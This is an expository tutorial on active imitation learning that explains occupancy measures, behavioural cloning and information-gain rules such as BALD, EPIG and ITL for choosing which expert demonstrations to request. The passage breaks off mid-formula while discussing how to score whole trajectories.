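# Choosing queries to an expert policy by information gain

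## Expert policies, demonstrations and occupancy measures

Active imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner copies an expert's behaviour and also chooses what the expert should demonstrate. The choice matters because demonstrations take a lot of human effort. For example, a person has to steer a robot arm through a whole task, or click through a whole website, while a computer records each step. If the learner can request only twenty demonstrations, some choices will teach it far more than others.

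*Active Fine-Tuning of Multi-Task Policies* (Bagatella, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with a household robot whose policy was already trained on other people's kitchens. The robot picks things up and puts them down well enough, but it cannot cook an omelette, and its owner will sit through only a few demonstrations. If it has several tasks to learn, it needs a way to choose which demonstrations to request, and so how to divide the expert's time among the tasks. This choice doesn't arise with a single task, since every demonstration shows the same thing.

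Collecting the same number of demonstrations for every task, the obvious default, can leave skill very uneven. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, trained one policy on 100 simulated household tasks with 200 demonstrations of each, about 1,950 hours of recorded teleoperation in total. In the team's own evaluation, the policy scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on 8, where 1 means complete success. Nor can anyone list the hard tasks in advance and collect more demonstrations of those, because which tasks are hard can depend on the policy. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, gave several policies the same 100 demonstrations per task on a real robot arm. One policy opened a drawer in every trial but never placed a marker in a holder, while another placed the marker in 88% of trials but never opened the drawer.

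A low score on a task does not imply that more demonstrations would raise it, so sending every demonstration to the lowest-scoring task may not be the best choice either. When Larchenko and colleagues mixed 70 human corrections into the training data for one weak task, the mean score rose from 0.267 to 0.367, but the increase was not statistically significant. The learner needs an estimate of how much a demonstration would teach, which requires defining some terms.

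### The decision process

The usual model is a Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot's joint angles and the position of a cup, and an action $a$ is what the robot does next. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A task $c$ defines success through a reward $R(s, c)$ for being in each state. Changing the task changes the reward but not the transition probabilities.

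A policy $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ gives the probability of each action in each state for each task. The expert policy is the one the expert follows, and the learner does not know it. Running a policy for $H$ steps, the horizon, produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ whose probability is

$$\mu_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, c)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. A query is whatever the learner asks for, and a demonstration is the trajectory that the expert produces in answer. Bagatella and colleagues allow for an imperfect hand: in their model the expert's action is the optimal one plus independent noise.

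A toy world with three states illustrates the definitions. A robot starts in a hall, where "left" leads to the kitchen and "right" to the pantry. From either room it can stay or go back to the hall. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the kitchen, and the horizon is three steps. The expert goes left in the hall and stays in the kitchen, so its trajectory is hall, kitchen, kitchen, with an undiscounted return of 2. The expert would go back to the hall from the pantry, but it never enters the pantry.

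### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning cuts demonstrations into state-action pairs and treats them as an ordinary supervised learning problem. The state (with the task) is the input, the expert's action is the label, and training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. Over $N$ pairs the learner minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k),$$

the form that the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives for current practice. If four recordings made in the hall show "left" three times and "right" once, the minimising policy goes left with probability 3/4.

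That loss contains no reward. The learner optimises agreement with the expert, which does not guarantee a good return. Bagatella and colleagues list the conditions needed for agreement to lead to a good return in the limit of plentiful data: the demonstrations come from an optimal policy, they cover the tasks of interest, and the class of policies is rich enough. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, connect agreement to return by first bounding the error on the supervised problem and then converting that bound into one on performance when the learned policy runs by itself.

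The conversion is needed because the loss constrains the policy only where there are examples. Demonstrations in the toy world contain only the pairs (hall, left) and (kitchen, stay), so two clones can fit them equally well and do opposite things in the pantry. A clone that makes one mistake in the hall ends up in the pantry, where it has no examples to follow, and over a long trajectory such errors can compound. Something similar may have happened to the policy that Larchenko and colleagues trained, which scored zero on cooking bacon, a task on which their previous year's system had scored 0.757. In seven of the ten test scenes, the bacon tray sat on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 cm below its height in all 199 training demonstrations. The policy also failed in the other three scenes, so the shelf probably does not fully explain the result.

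### Occupancy measures

Which states a policy visits, and how often, is therefore something to measure. The occupancy measure does this. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) credits the definition to Puterman (1994), and there are two forms in common use. Over a fixed horizon the occupancy is the expected number of visits to a state,

$$\bar d_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

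and for a process without a fixed end it is a discounted frequency,

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the second form sum to 1 over all states. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this form as the share of expected visits that falls on each state when the trajectory has a probability $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step. Both definitions extend to state-action pairs if one counts $(s_t, a_t)$ instead of $s_t$.

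Here are both forms for three policies in the toy world. The policies differ only in what they do in the hall, and the discount factor is 1/2.

| Action in the hall | Expected visits in three steps (hall, kitchen, pantry) | Discounted occupancy (hall, kitchen, pantry) |
|---|---|---|
| always left | 1, 2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| always right | 2, 0, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |
| left with probability 3/4 | 1.25, 1.5, 0.25 | 8/15, 6/15, 1/15 |

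For the last row, the robot is certain to be in the hall at step 0. At step 1 it is in the kitchen with probability 3/4 and in the pantry with probability 1/4. At step 2 it is in the kitchen with probability 3/4 and back in the hall with probability 1/4. Adding the probabilities for each room gives 1.25 for the hall, 1.5 for the kitchen and 0.25 for the pantry.

The first two rows show that swapping "left" for "right" at step 0 changes the trajectory to hall, pantry, hall. The trajectory no longer includes the kitchen, and the return falls from 2 to 0, although the policy has not changed in the kitchen or the pantry. In a photograph collection, by contrast, mislabelling one picture does not affect which picture comes next.

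The two forms have different units. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), from the neighbouring field of travel modelling, warns against mixing them. Visit counts for a finite trip, multiplied by the number of travellers, predict traffic on a road, while the discounted form is a probability distribution. The discounted form also obeys a conservation law: the mass at a state equals the mass that starts there plus the discounted mass that flows in. The hall in the second row satisfies this law, since $\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac13 = \frac23$.

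Two facts make occupancy useful for imitation. The first is that the expected return is the sum, over states and actions, of (unnormalised) occupancy times reward, as *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out. In the toy world the reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, so the three policies have expected returns of 2, 0 and 1.5, equal to their kitchen visits in the table. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy therefore matches the expert's return, whatever the reward is.

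The other fact is that one can recover the policy from the occupancy of state-action pairs by dividing the occupancy of each pair by the total for its state. For the third policy, (hall, left) has 0.9375 expected visits out of 1.25 for the hall, which gives 3/4. This works only at states with positive occupancy. An expert that always goes left never reaches the pantry, so its occupancy is the same whatever it would do there. Several papers call the correspondence between policies and occupancies one-to-one, which is true only with this condition, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it. If a policy may act differently at different steps, occupancies summed over steps are not enough to recover it, so *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) keeps a separate distribution for each step of the horizon.

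A learner could use its whole query budget to find out what the expert does in states the expert never visits, which would not help an accurate copy. Weighting each state by the expert's occupancy prevents this, but the weighting is circular because the occupancy depends on the policy the learner is trying to discover.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. If an unknown quantity $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

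$$\mathcal{H}(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none.

Now suppose that someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed one, and you may watch a single toss before guessing which it was. Your uncertainty about the coin starts at 1 bit. Tails, which has probability 1/4, proves that the coin is fair and leaves nothing to learn. Heads, with probability 3/4, raises the chance of the two-headed coin to 2/3 and leaves 0.918 bits. On average $\frac34 \times 0.918 \approx 0.689$ bits remain, so the toss is worth about 0.311 bits. This average reduction is the mutual information between the coin and the toss,

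$$\mathcal{I}(X; Y) = \mathcal{H}(X) - \mathcal{H}(X \mid Y),$$

where $\mathcal{H}(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy left in $X$ after seeing $Y$, averaged over the possible values of $Y$. When $Y$ is the answer to a query that the learner has yet to make, people usually call the same number the expected information gain. The averaging is essential, because the learner has to choose before it sees the answer.

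Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also compute it from the toss, as the 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the outcome minus the 0.5 bits that would remain if you knew which coin it was. That remainder is randomness that no amount of watching removes. If you already know a coin is fair, the outcome of a toss is maximally uncertain, but the information gain is zero. Similarly, a learner may be unable to predict a shaky demonstrator's next wobble and still have nothing to learn from it.

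A demonstration's information gain depends on the target $X$. Suppose $X$ is the expert's action in the hall, and the learner assigns left and right equal probability. A noiseless demonstration that starts in the hall then gains 1 bit, while one that starts in the kitchen gains nothing because the expert stays there.

### The active learning loop

In active learning, a learner picks its own training data. *When and What to Teach* (2026) traces selective requests for expert help back to this practice. The learner keeps a model of what it has learned and how uncertain it is. It scores each candidate query with a function called an acquisition rule and asks the one with the highest score. It then adds the answer to the dataset, updates the model and rescores the queries, repeating until the budget runs out.

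*RECALL* (2026) applies the loop to a robot policy. The policy attempts simulated tasks, and the system marks the states where the policy's uncertainty is high. The experimenters reset the simulator to those states, record an expert finishing the task from each, and fine-tune the policy on the recordings. They also collect the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks from ordinary starting states as a comparison, because an improvement could otherwise come from having more data.

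A query can start from a point where the learner is not in trouble. In *Missing Bridges* (Jacobson, Qureshi and Xue, 2026), the learner shows the expert a source state and a destination state and asks for a demonstration of how to get from one to the other. In the version of the loop that Bagatella and colleagues study, the learner names a task and the expert demonstrates it from beginning to end. The learner has $N$ such queries and knows the distribution over the tasks it will have to perform. It chooses each query based on all the demonstrations so far, and it may retrain the policy after every demonstration or only after a batch. It has no access to the policy's original training data.

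Bagatella and colleagues' algorithm, AMF (Active Multi-task Fine-tuning), uses an acquisition rule that requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about the expert's actions in the states the expert visits.

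## Information gain as a rule for choosing labelled examples

The idea of scoring a query by its expected information comes from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's entropy to experiments. The experimenter starts with a prior distribution over unknown parameters $\theta$, chooses a design $x$ and observes an outcome $y$. Lindley's measure is the expected information gain about $\theta$, written $\mathcal{I}(\theta; y \mid x)$.

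For example, in the coin toss worth 0.311 bits, $\theta$ is the identity of the coin. Lindley intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions, so it involves no costs or payoffs. In active learning, the design is the input the learner selects, and the outcome is that input's label. If an imitator can ask the expert about one state at a time, $x$ is a state and $y$ is the expert's action there.

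Many of the calculations below use normal distributions, whose entropy depends only on their variance. An observation that cuts the variance from $v$ to $v'$ gains $\frac12\log_2(v/v')$ bits, so halving the variance gains half a bit.

### MacKay's three targets

Lindley's measure leaves open what $\theta$ should be. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, considered three options, each of which gives a different rule for choosing data. The learner can seek information about the model's parameters, about its predictions in a limited region (perhaps at a single point), or about which of several models is right. For predictions at several points, MacKay proposed averaging the information gained about each.

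The documentation of laplax, a software library that estimates the uncertainty of neural networks, reproduces the first rule. If $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the model's prediction at $x$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise, a label at $x$ gains

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

bits about the parameters. The label has variance $\sigma^2(x)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ before the learner knows the parameters and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ once it knows them, and the formula compares the two. If the noise is the same everywhere, the best query is wherever the prediction is most uncertain.

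The input where the prediction is most uncertain is often at the edge of the input range. Suppose the model is a straight line through the origin, $y=\theta x+\varepsilon$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The variance of the prediction is $x^2$ times the variance of $\theta$, so every query is at $-1$ or $1$. The textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs* states more generally that the best design for learning regression coefficients puts its inputs at the corners of the region.

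Corner queries are efficient if the line is the right model. If the true function is $x^3$, the labels at $-1$ and $1$ are $-1$ and $1$ plus noise, which is consistent with a line of slope 1. The learner becomes more certain of that line with each query, although it predicts 0.5 at $x=0.5$, where the true value is 0.125. Choosing queries to learn about the prediction at 0.5 would not help, because the model treats every label as evidence about the same slope, and labels at the ends are the strongest evidence. MacKay warned that all three criteria assume a correct hypothesis space and that this might prove to be their main weakness. Information gain is an expectation under the learner's own model, so it leaves out the value of discovering that the model is wrong unless the model allows for that possibility.

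### Separating noise from ignorance

An expert's action is often a choice among a few options, so the formula for normal distributions does not apply. Calculating the drop in parameter entropy directly takes a lot of computation, because the learner would have to update its beliefs for every possible answer to every candidate query, then measure the entropy of a distribution over possibly thousands of parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) avoided this in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* by rearranging the calculation.

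Write $D$ for the data so far. Because mutual information is symmetric, the learner can compute the gain from the label instead of the parameters, as with the coin toss:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{I}(\theta; y \mid x, D) &= \mathcal{H}(\theta\mid D)-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathcal{H}(\theta\mid x,y,D)\big]\\
&=\mathcal{H}(y\mid x,D)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big[\mathcal{H}(y\mid x,\theta)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

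The second line uses only entropies of the label. The first term is the predictive entropy, which measures the learner's total uncertainty about the label. The second is the expected conditional entropy, the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the parameters. The rule is called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, because the difference is large when plausible parameter settings make confident predictions that contradict each other.

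Two states show why the subtraction matters. In the first, a robot carries a cup towards a pillar, and earlier demonstrations have shown that the expert passes on the left half the time and on the right half the time. In the second, the robot stands at an unfamiliar cupboard. The expert always opens it the same way, but the learner considers sliding the door and pulling it equally likely. In both states, the learner's prediction of the expert's action has an entropy of one bit. At the pillar, that bit of uncertainty would remain even if the learner knew the expert policy exactly, so the gain is $1-1=0$. At the cupboard, knowing the policy would remove all the uncertainty, so the gain is $1-0=1$ bit. If the expert mistakenly did the opposite at the cupboard one time in ten, the conditional entropy would be 0.469 bits, and a label would still gain 0.531 bits.

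A learner that queried wherever the predictive entropy was highest would rank the pillar and the cupboard equally. Houlsby and colleagues describe how this rule fails in classification by repeatedly querying points near the boundary between two classes or in regions where the labels are noisy. The rule works in regression when the noise is the same everywhere, because the second term is then constant and does not affect the ranking.

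To estimate information gain, the learner can draw several parameter settings from its current beliefs and treat them as a committee. It averages the members' predicted probabilities, computes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average of the members' own entropies. An older method, query by committee, lets each member vote for one answer and queries the input with the most evenly split vote. This ignores how confident the members are. If one of two members gives "left" a probability of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.49, their votes split, but the expected information gain from a label is only about 0.0003 bits. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the votes also split, but the expected gain is 0.92 bits.

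### Information about predictions

BALD chooses queries for the information they give about the parameters, whether or not those parameters affect anything the learner will have to do. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be independent unknown numbers, normally distributed with variances 4 and 1. Query A returns $a$ plus noise and query B returns $b$ plus noise, with noise variance 1 in both cases. The learner will later be tested on inputs that depend only on $b$.

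| Target | Bits from query A | Bits from query B |
|---|---|---|
| the parameters, $a$ and $b$ | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| the test function, $b$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| a noisy test label, $b$ plus new noise | 0 | 0.21 |

In the first row, MacKay's formula gives $\frac12\log_2(1+4)=1.16$ bits for A and $\frac12\log_2(1+1)=0.5$ bits for B. In the second row, A gains nothing because $a$ has no connection with $b$, while B halves the variance of $b$. In the third row, the target is a label that has not been measured yet. Its variance is 2 before query B (1 from $b$ and 1 from the new noise) and 1.5 afterwards, so the gain is $\frac12\log_2(2/1.5)=0.21$ bits. The gain is smaller because no query can reduce the new noise.

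BALD selects query A first. That cuts the variance of $a$ to 0.8, so a second A query would gain 0.42 bits, which is less than B would gain, and BALD selects B next. Over five queries, it selects A three times and B twice, which leaves $b$ with a variance of 1/3. Five B queries would have left 1/6. BALD wastes more queries as the number of irrelevant unknowns grows. With ten quantities like $a$, it would use its first ten queries on them before selecting B.

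Statisticians had already separated the two kinds of target. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, set Lindley's measure beside a predictive information with a similar definition. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, turned information about predictions into a general rule for active learning, the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It requires a distribution $p_*$ of the inputs on which the learner will have to make predictions. The score of a candidate $x$ is the information that its label $y$ carries about the label $y_*$ of a random test input $x_*$, averaged over test inputs:

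$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*\sim p_*}\big[\mathcal{I}(y;y_*\mid x,x_*)\big].$$

The last row of the table is EPIG for the example. Using noisy labels as the target lowers the scores, but with a single test input and normal distributions the same query still scores highest, because both versions of the score are higher the more the query reduces the variance of $b$.

For classification, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that maximising EPIG is the same as minimising the learner's expected cross-entropy loss on test inputs after it gets the label. Behavioural cloning uses the same kind of loss, the negative log-probability of the expert's action. So if $p_*$ is the distribution of states the expert visits, labelling the state with the highest EPIG should lower the cloning loss in those states the most, as long as the learner's model is right.

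### Gaussian processes

The example had two independent unknowns, but a learner usually has many related ones, such as the right grip for cups of slightly different sizes. A Gaussian process models these relations. It is a probability distribution over functions $f$ under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. A typical kernel is near its maximum when the inputs are close together and falls towards zero as they move apart, so a label at one input also gives information about the values at nearby inputs.

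After $n$ noisy labels at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the variance that remains at any input $x$ is

$$\sigma_n^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_n(x)^{\top}\big(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma_\varepsilon^2\mathbf{I}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n(x).$$

Here the vector $\mathbf{k}_n(x)$ holds the covariances between $f(x)$ and the function values at the queried inputs, the matrix $\mathbf{K}_n$ holds the covariances among those values, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. With a single label at $x_1$, the formula becomes

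$$\sigma_1^2(x)=k(x,x)-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

A label reduces the variance at $x$ more when the queried input is strongly related to $x$ and the noise is small. For query B, where the queried value and the test value are both $b$, the formula gives $1-\frac{1}{1+1}=\frac12$, as before.

These formulas do not depend on the labels. If the kernel and the noise variance are known, the learner can compute exactly how much a query will reduce its uncertainty before it receives the label. This is convenient, but it also means that surprising labels never change which queries the learner chooses, even if its kernel is wrong.

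Gaussian processes also provide an extreme case of BALD's problem. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider the kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2)$, noise of variance 1 and test inputs between 0 and 1. The learner queries the $M$ inputs $M, 2M,\dots,M^2$. For $M=10$ these are $10, 20,\dots,100$, which are so far apart that the function's values there are practically independent. Each label therefore gives half a bit of information about the function, about five bits in total. However, even the function's value at the nearest query, 10, has a correlation below $10^{-35}$ with its value at any test input. As $M$ grows, the information about the function grows without limit while the information about the test predictions goes to zero.

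### EPIG compared with BALD

Experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that the problem also arises in less contrived settings. In one experiment, the inputs were points in a plane, with two classes and a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points. Over 100 runs with a budget of 50 labels each, BALD did much worse than random choice because it kept picking outliers, while EPIG performed well despite the large pool. BALD's accuracy also fell as the pool grew, even though every pool came from the same distribution, because a larger pool contains more outliers to pick. The paper cites a similar finding by Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), who tested BALD on questions about images and found that it did not beat random choice until they removed a substantial part of the pool.

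On three standard datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings), with a random forest and a neural network as the models, EPIG was clearly better than BALD in some cases and about equal in others. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, EPIG had an appreciable lead when the pool held all ten digits in equal numbers and the task was to recognise all of them. The lead was much larger when the task was only to tell 1s from 7s and the pool still contained every digit, because nothing in BALD's selection rule steers it away from the other eight digits.

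EPIG kept most of its advantage on the digits even when it sampled its target inputs from the pool instead of the test distribution. That matters for imitation, because the learner does not know exactly which states the expert visits. But the evidence is weak, because a pool of digits that includes the 1s and 7s probably resembles the test set more than an untrained policy's states resemble an expert's. EPIG can also require more computation than BALD. With $K$ sampled parameter settings and $M$ sampled test inputs, the computation for each candidate grows with $M\times K$, while for BALD in classification it grows with $K$.

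Work since these 2023 results has qualified the case for using predictions as the only target. In *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning*, Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) studied Gaussian processes whose kernels have unknown settings, or hyperparameters, such as the lengthscale, which is the distance over which values stay related. They argue that EPIG spreads its queries well but neglects what they reveal about the hyperparameters, on which every later estimate of uncertainty depends. BALD has the opposite fault when it targets the hyperparameters. It lines queries up along particular axes to measure the lengthscales and may query the same input twice to measure the noise, which leaves much of the space unexplored.

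Their rule, HIPE, adds the two scores together. The sum has a clear meaning when both scores have the same weight. Writing $\theta$ for the hyperparameters and $\mathbf{y}$ for the labels of a whole batch of queries, the joint gain splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{I}(y_*,\theta;\mathbf{y})=\mathcal{I}(\theta;\mathbf{y})+\mathcal{I}(y_*;\mathbf{y}\mid\theta).$$

The first part is BALD's score for the hyperparameters, and the second is EPIG's score with the hyperparameters known. Because the two can differ greatly in size, Hvarfner and colleagues multiply the BALD part by the information the hyperparameters carry about the test labels. Learning the hyperparameters therefore counts for less if the predictions hardly depend on them.

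In the reported experiments, HIPE predicted more accurately than standard ways of choosing the first queries and identified the hyperparameters better, especially when the learner had to choose large batches and had only a few rounds. A robot's owner who records several demonstrations before the next round of training is in a similar situation. Treating the hyperparameters as unknown also partly addresses MacKay's warning, because the learner can discover that it had the wrong lengthscale, although it still cannot discover that no lengthscale fits.

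### Targets outside the reach of queries

The inputs a learner must learn about often differ from the inputs it can query. For example, a robot may have to identify dangerous controller settings without trying them. Learning about specified targets from a restricted set of queries is called transductive active learning. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of it. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of target inputs and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of inputs that the learner can query. Either set may contain the other, or they may not overlap.

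Their main rule, ITL (information-based transductive learning), chooses the query whose label carries the most information about all the target values together:

$$x_n=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{I}(f_{\mathcal{T}};y_x\mid D_{n-1}),$$

where $f_{\mathcal{T}}$ stands for the function's values at every target and $D_{n-1}$ for the data from the first $n-1$ queries. A companion rule, VTL, minimises the sum of the variances at the targets instead.

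Unlike EPIG, ITL treats the targets jointly. Suppose ten test inputs share one unknown value and an eleventh has a separate, equally uncertain value. One query measures the shared value and another measures the separate one, with the same noise. ITL scores the two queries equally because each resolves the same amount of uncertainty about the whole set. EPIG, with its test inputs spread evenly over the eleven, scores the first query ten times higher. EPIG's weighting suits a learner whose performance is an average over test inputs, while ITL's suits one that has to get every target right.

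If the learner can query only inputs that are themselves targets, ITL reduces to MacKay's rule for parameters. Once the learner knows the function value at $x$, a noisy label there adds no information about anything else, so ITL's score is the information the label gives about that value. If the noise is equal everywhere, the learner queries the point of highest variance. Choosing targets therefore changes the queries only if the learner can also query inputs that are not targets.

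Hübotter and colleagues tested the rules on simulated Gaussian processes. ITL and VTL reduced uncertainty about the targets faster than choosing points at random or querying the point of highest variance. They also beat a version of the highest-variance rule that could query only the targets, because points just outside the target region can be informative about it. Their advantage over the ordinary highest-variance rule grew as the target region shrank relative to the domain.

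### Greedy selection

All these rules choose the best next query, but a learner allowed twenty queries would ideally choose the best set of twenty. Finding that set is computationally intractable in general, as Houlsby and colleagues note, so learners work greedily, choosing the best single query at each step.

Greedy selection has a guarantee if the score shows diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Let $F(X)$ be the information from a set of queries $X$. The function $F$ is submodular if, whenever $X$ is contained in a larger set $Y$, a further query $x$ outside $Y$ adds at least as much to $X$ as it does to $Y$:

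$$F(X\cup\{x\})-F(X)\ \ge\ F(Y\cup\{x\})-F(Y).$$

Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if a score is submodular and never falls as queries are added, the greedy set achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the highest score possible for a set of the same size.

Information about one quantity does not always have diminishing returns. Suppose the target is the weight of a parcel, with variance 1. A precise scale has noise of variance 1, but its zero point has an unknown offset of variance 9. A crude scale has noise of variance 9 and no offset. The learner has two queries, and for each it can weigh the parcel on either scale or read the precise scale while it is empty.

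Weighing the parcel on the precise scale gains 0.069 bits, because the offset hides the weight. Reading the empty scale gains nothing about the parcel. The crude scale gains 0.076 bits, so a greedy learner uses it first. A second crude weighing is then the best remaining option and brings the total to 0.145 bits. Reading the precise scale empty and then with the parcel on it would have gained 0.305 bits, more than twice as much. Information gain is not submodular here, because the empty reading tells the learner about the parcel only when combined with another reading.

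Diminishing returns do hold for a Gaussian process if every point the learner can query is also a target, so that $\mathcal{S}$ lies inside $\mathcal{T}$. Given the true values at all the targets, the only uncertainty left in the labels is independent noise. The information from a set of queries is therefore the joint entropy of their labels minus a fixed noise entropy for each label. A new label adds less entropy when the learner already has more labels to predict it from, so the score is submodular.

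This condition excludes many of the cases where a target would be useful, such as when a learner can query far more than it needs to know. Hübotter and colleagues assume submodularity in their theorems and discuss which results still hold when submodularity is only approximate.

### The convergence theorem

Even unlimited queries may leave some uncertainty about a target that the learner cannot query. Hübotter and colleagues define this irreducible uncertainty as the variance at $x$ given the exact function values everywhere in $\mathcal{S}$:

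$$\eta_{\mathcal{S}}^2(x)=\operatorname{Var}\big[f(x)\mid f_{\mathcal{S}}\big].$$

For example, suppose a target has a correlation of 0.8 with the only input the learner can query, and that the target, the input and the noise each have variance 1. One label lowers the target's variance to 0.68, and four lower it to 0.488. The variance stays above $1-0.8^2=0.36$ however many labels the learner collects.

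The theorem bounds how far ITL and VTL remain from this floor. It also uses the information capacity $\gamma_{\mathcal{T},\mathcal{S}}(n)$, the most information about the targets that any $n$ queries in $\mathcal{S}$ could provide. For every target $x$ and every $n$,

$$\sigma_n^2(x)\ \le\ \eta_{\mathcal{S}}^2(x)+C\,\frac{\gamma_{\mathcal{T},\mathcal{S}}(n)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the learner can query the target itself, the floor is zero and the bound improves to a constant times $\gamma_{\mathcal{T},\mathcal{S}}(n)/n$. The second term vanishes as $n$ grows if the capacity grows slowly enough, which is the case for several common kernels. When the only unknown is a single number like $b$, for instance, the capacity is $\frac12\log_2(1+n)$. A smaller set of targets can have a much smaller capacity and hence a tighter bound, which is the theoretical argument for choosing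 a narrow target.

The proof assumes that the function is a draw from a Gaussian process with a known mean and kernel, that the noise is independent and normal with known variance, that the capacity over the whole domain grows more slowly than $n$, and that the score is submodular. It covers only ITL and VTL and does not compare them with random selection, which may also reach the floor. The evidence that ITL and VTL reach it faster comes from the experiments.

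A second theorem drops the assumption that the function is a random draw. The function can be any fixed one that is smooth enough by the kernel's own measure, and the bound applies to the actual error of the prediction instead of its variance. With high probability, the error at a target is at most

$$\beta_n\,\big(\eta_{\mathcal{S}}(x)+\nu_n\big),$$

where $\nu_n$ is the square root of the second term in the first theorem and $\beta_n$ increases with the capacity over the whole domain. The guaranteed rate can be slow. If both capacities grow like $\log n$, the reducible part of the error bound falls like $\log n/n^{1/4}$, and $n^{1/4}$ increases only tenfold when the learner asks 10,000 times as many questions. The irreducible part does not fall at all, and the growth of $\beta_n$ can even make it larger. The learner also still needs a kernel that suits the function, so MacKay's warning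 applies here too.

Both theorems apply when the sets $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{T}$ stay fixed and each query returns one label at the input the learner picked. Bagatella and colleagues extend the variance bound to demonstrations, where the learner picks a task but not the states that the expert will label.

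## What changes when the expert's answer is a trajectory

When a learner queries the expert for a demonstration, it chooses only a task or a start state, and the expert and the environment then determine which states are labeled. The learner needs to predict well in the states the expert visits, but it cannot list them because they depend on the policy it is learning. The labels along one trajectory also provide overlapping information. When the learner acts for itself, its mistakes can take it to states that no demonstration contained.

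### Labels the learner did not choose

Suppose the learner in the toy world knows nothing about the expert. In each of the three rooms, it treats the two possible actions as equally likely and independent of the expert's choices elsewhere, so it has three bits to learn. A three-step demonstration from the hall reveals the expert's action there and then its action in whichever room it enters. The third action adds nothing, because by then the robot is in a room where the expert has already acted. The learner gains two bits from three labels, and it cannot choose whether the second bit concerns the kitchen or the pantry. On average, the demonstration provides only half a bit about the expert's action in the pantry, while a label there provides one.

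The score of a demonstration has to average over both the states the expert might visit and the actions it might take. Even with a Gaussian process, the learner can't calculate in advance exactly how much a demonstration will reduce its uncertainty, because the reduction depends on which states the expert visits.

One benefit of this lack of control is that the expert labels only states it visits. A learner that picks states for itself needs a sample of the states that matter. Someone who wants to classify photographs can usually collect thousands of unlabelled ones cheaply, but to find out where the expert would be at step 30, the learner has to have the expert act through all the earlier steps, and the expert has then already labelled them. The learner can instead simulate its own policy or, as AMF does, reweight the trajectories it already has.

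### Fifty labels of one unknown

Imagine a demonstration in which the expert pushes open a heavy door over 50 steps. The right force is a single unknown number with variance 1, and each step records that number plus independent noise of variance 1. One label alone would gain $\frac12\log_2(1+1)=0.5$ bits. Adding up 50 such gains gives 25 bits, but the whole demonstration gains only

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+50)\approx 2.84\text{ bits}.$$

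After the first label, the second gains 0.29 bits, the tenth 0.07 and the fiftieth 0.014.

Adding separate gains can also put demonstrations in the wrong order. Suppose another task takes ten steps, each of which depends on a different unknown number, with the same variances as before. Its demonstration gains five bits. A rule that adds separate gains prefers the door by 25 to 5, although the shorter demonstration is worth almost twice as much. For a Gaussian process, the correct score for a known sequence of states is

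$$\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\big(\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{K}/\sigma_\varepsilon^2\big),$$

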